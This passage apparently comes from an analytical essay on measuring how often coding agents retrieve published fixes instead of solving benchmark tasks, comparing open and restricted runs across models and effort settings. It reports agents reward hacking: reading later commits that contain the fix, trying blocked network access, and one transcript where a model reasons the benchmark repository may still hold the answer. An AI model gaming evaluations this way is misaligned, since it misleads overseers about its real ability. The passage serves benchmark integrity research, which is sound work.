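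Measuring strength by the open score would create an artificial relationship between strength and the drop, because retrieval raises the open score and makes models that retrieve more look stronger. In Sun and colleagues' table, Kimi K3 has both the highest open score and the highest recovered share, partly because the open score depends on the recovered share. An evaluator should measure strength with a restricted run, preferably a different one from the run used to calculate the drop. If the same run is used for both, a model that happens to do badly in it will appear both weaker and more dependent on retrieval.

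Audits also give conflicting results. In Liu and Han's audit, Claude models almost never fetched the fix, while DeepSeek and Qwen models usually did. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counted reward hacks on five sets of agent tasks and found that rates generally rose from one release to the next. On 49 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro, the rate rose from 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5. It then fell with the next releases, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Agents didn't have the same access to the history and the network in every run, and the paper treats the rates as descriptions of the releases, not fixed properties of the models.

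*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) likewise concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones. It tested eight models on 20 tasks, with three runs of each, so it could easily have missed a rare behaviour. Still, if newer, stronger models can retrieve less than their predecessors, greater ability doesn't necessarily bring more retrieval. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, draws no general conclusion about model size from reward-hacking rates, because models differ in their training, prompts and tasks as well.

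### Ability and inclination

The recovered share is how often an agent looks for an answer multiplied by how often it then succeeds in finding and using one. An agent that searches on 60% of the tasks it can't solve and succeeds half the time has the same recovered share, 30%, as an agent that searches on 30% of them and always succeeds. A developer who wants to reduce retrieval would need to know which of these agents they have.

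Stronger models may search for answers less often but succeed more often when they do. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studied shortcuts on science questions, such as guessing an answer and checking it, rather than retrieval. Weaker models took shortcuts more often when they couldn't solve a problem properly, with a correlation of −0.86 between accuracy and the rate of shortcuts. But stronger models' shortcuts were more likely to earn credit. If retrieval works the same way, a stronger model could have a higher or lower recovered share, depending on which effect is larger.

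A model's ability to retrieve an answer depends partly on working out where the answer might be. In one transcript in *Coding or Cheating?*, the model reasoned that benchmarks copy a repository as it was before the fix, and suspected that the later commit might still be stored there. A model that didn't know how people build benchmarks would be less likely to look.

Training can change how inclined a model is to exploit loopholes without changing the underlying model much. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of V3 given further reinforcement learning. On a test of reward hacking with tools, V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. This is only one pair of models, and the further training could also have made R1-Zero better at finding loopholes.

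Sun and colleagues' comparison of effort settings separates inclination from offline ability more clearly, because the model stays the same.

| Effort | GPT-5.6-sol, open | GPT-5.6-sol, restricted | Recovered share | Claude Sonnet 5, open | Claude Sonnet 5, restricted | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65.9% | 43.2% | 40% | 59.1% | 50.0% | 18% |
| low | 61.4% | 59.1% | 6% | 54.5% | 56.8% | −5% |
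| medium | 72.7% | 56.8% | 37% | 52.3% | 52.3% | 0% |
| high | 72.7% | 61.4% | 29% | 61.4% | 47.7% | 26% |
| xhigh | 77.3% | 59.1% | 44% | 79.5% | 50.0% | 59% |

GPT-5.6-sol scored 59.1% offline at both low and xhigh effort, but its drop was 2.3 points at low effort and 18.2 at xhigh. It also retrieved the fix much more often at xhigh, reading the commit that contained it on 75.0% of tasks, compared with 15.9% at low effort. Sonnet's open score rose by 25 points between low and xhigh effort while its restricted score fell slightly, so nearly all the apparent benefit of more effort on these tasks depended on access to what the restricted runs blocked.

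GPT-5.6-sol has a recovered share of 40% with reasoning turned off (the "none" setting), which doesn't fit a simple rule that more effort brings more retrieval. Sun and colleagues found that agents sometimes compensate for the lack of reasoning by taking more steps, which may give them more chances to come across the fix. The pattern could also be partly chance, since there were 44 tasks with one attempt at each.

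Sun and colleagues also counted attempts to find answers online in the restricted runs, where the network controls blocked them. GPT-5.6-sol tried this on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh. Blocked attempts are a useful measure of an agent's inclination to look for answers online, at least when it doesn't know it is offline, because they don't depend on whether it would have found anything.

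Prompts and harnesses can also change which model appears to be the stronger retriever. In OpenFrontiers, Claude Sonnet 5.5's recovered share was 15% under the native protocol, compared with 34% for Kimi-K3. When the harness kept prompting the agents to continue, Claude's share rose to 56% while Kimi's stayed at about a third.

In the tests of science questions, by contrast, stronger warnings against shortcuts reduced their use, and the models declined to answer more often. An evaluator could therefore compare agents' ability to retrieve answers by telling all of them that they may look answers up, or compare their inclination to retrieve by giving all of them the same neutral prompt. With either prompt, the models should run in the same harness with comparable effort settings. Effort is difficult to match across companies because one company's "high" setting may not mean the same amount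 of reasoning as another's.

### When the recovered share is wrong

The recovered share equals r only if access never makes a model fail a task it would otherwise have solved. At low effort, GPT-5.6-luna passed 17 of the 44 tasks with access and 21 without, which gives a recovered share of −17%. A rate of retrieval can't be negative. Luna may have wasted effort on the history or copied something unsuitable, though chance could also explain a difference of four tasks.

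If access sometimes makes a model fail tasks it would otherwise solve, Tian and Pearl's formulas give only a lower bound. Opus 4.8's two scores on SWE-Bench Pro correspond to about 197 failures without access and 94 with it. The simplest explanation is that access let the model solve 103 of the 197 tasks it had failed, or 52%. But access could also have let it solve all 197 and made it fail 94 others that it had passed offline, which would put the share at 100%. This is very implausible, but the two scores alone can't rule it out.

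Task-by-task results narrow the range. At the highest effort settings, the eight models Sun and colleagues tested together lost 76 solves in the restricted runs and gained only six. So access can't have prevented many solves, at least on those tasks.

The recovered share also assumes that the restriction removes only answers. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 tasks in a sealed run, 75 when it can read documentation but not the fix, and 85 with full access. Comparing the sealed run with full access gives a recovered share of 15 out of 30, or 50%. But with access to the fixes, the model solved only 10 of the 25 tasks it couldn't solve with documentation, or 40%. If another model already knows the documentation from training, its recovered share won't include this error, so comparing the two models will be unfair.

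Cost limits can have the same effect. Sun and colleagues followed a rule that counts a pass as a failure if the attempt cost more than $5. Working out a fix may cost more than copying it, so an expensive model could derive a fix in the restricted run and still fail for exceeding the limit. This would raise its recovered share relative to a cheaper model's.

Even when the restriction works perfectly, two models' shares are based on different sets of tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, Composer failed about 336 tasks offline and Opus about 197. Opus's failures probably include a larger proportion of defective tasks that only the published fix can pass, because Opus solved more of the other tasks. Copying the fix is especially useful on defective tasks, so Opus could have the higher share without being better at retrieval or more inclined to use it. On other benchmarks, the answers to the hardest tasks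 may be hard to find, which would lower a strong model's share instead.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by comparing the models only on tasks that both fail offline. Outcomes vary between runs, so the evaluator would need several restricted attempts by each model to identify those tasks. New open runs on them would then measure how many answers each model retrieves.
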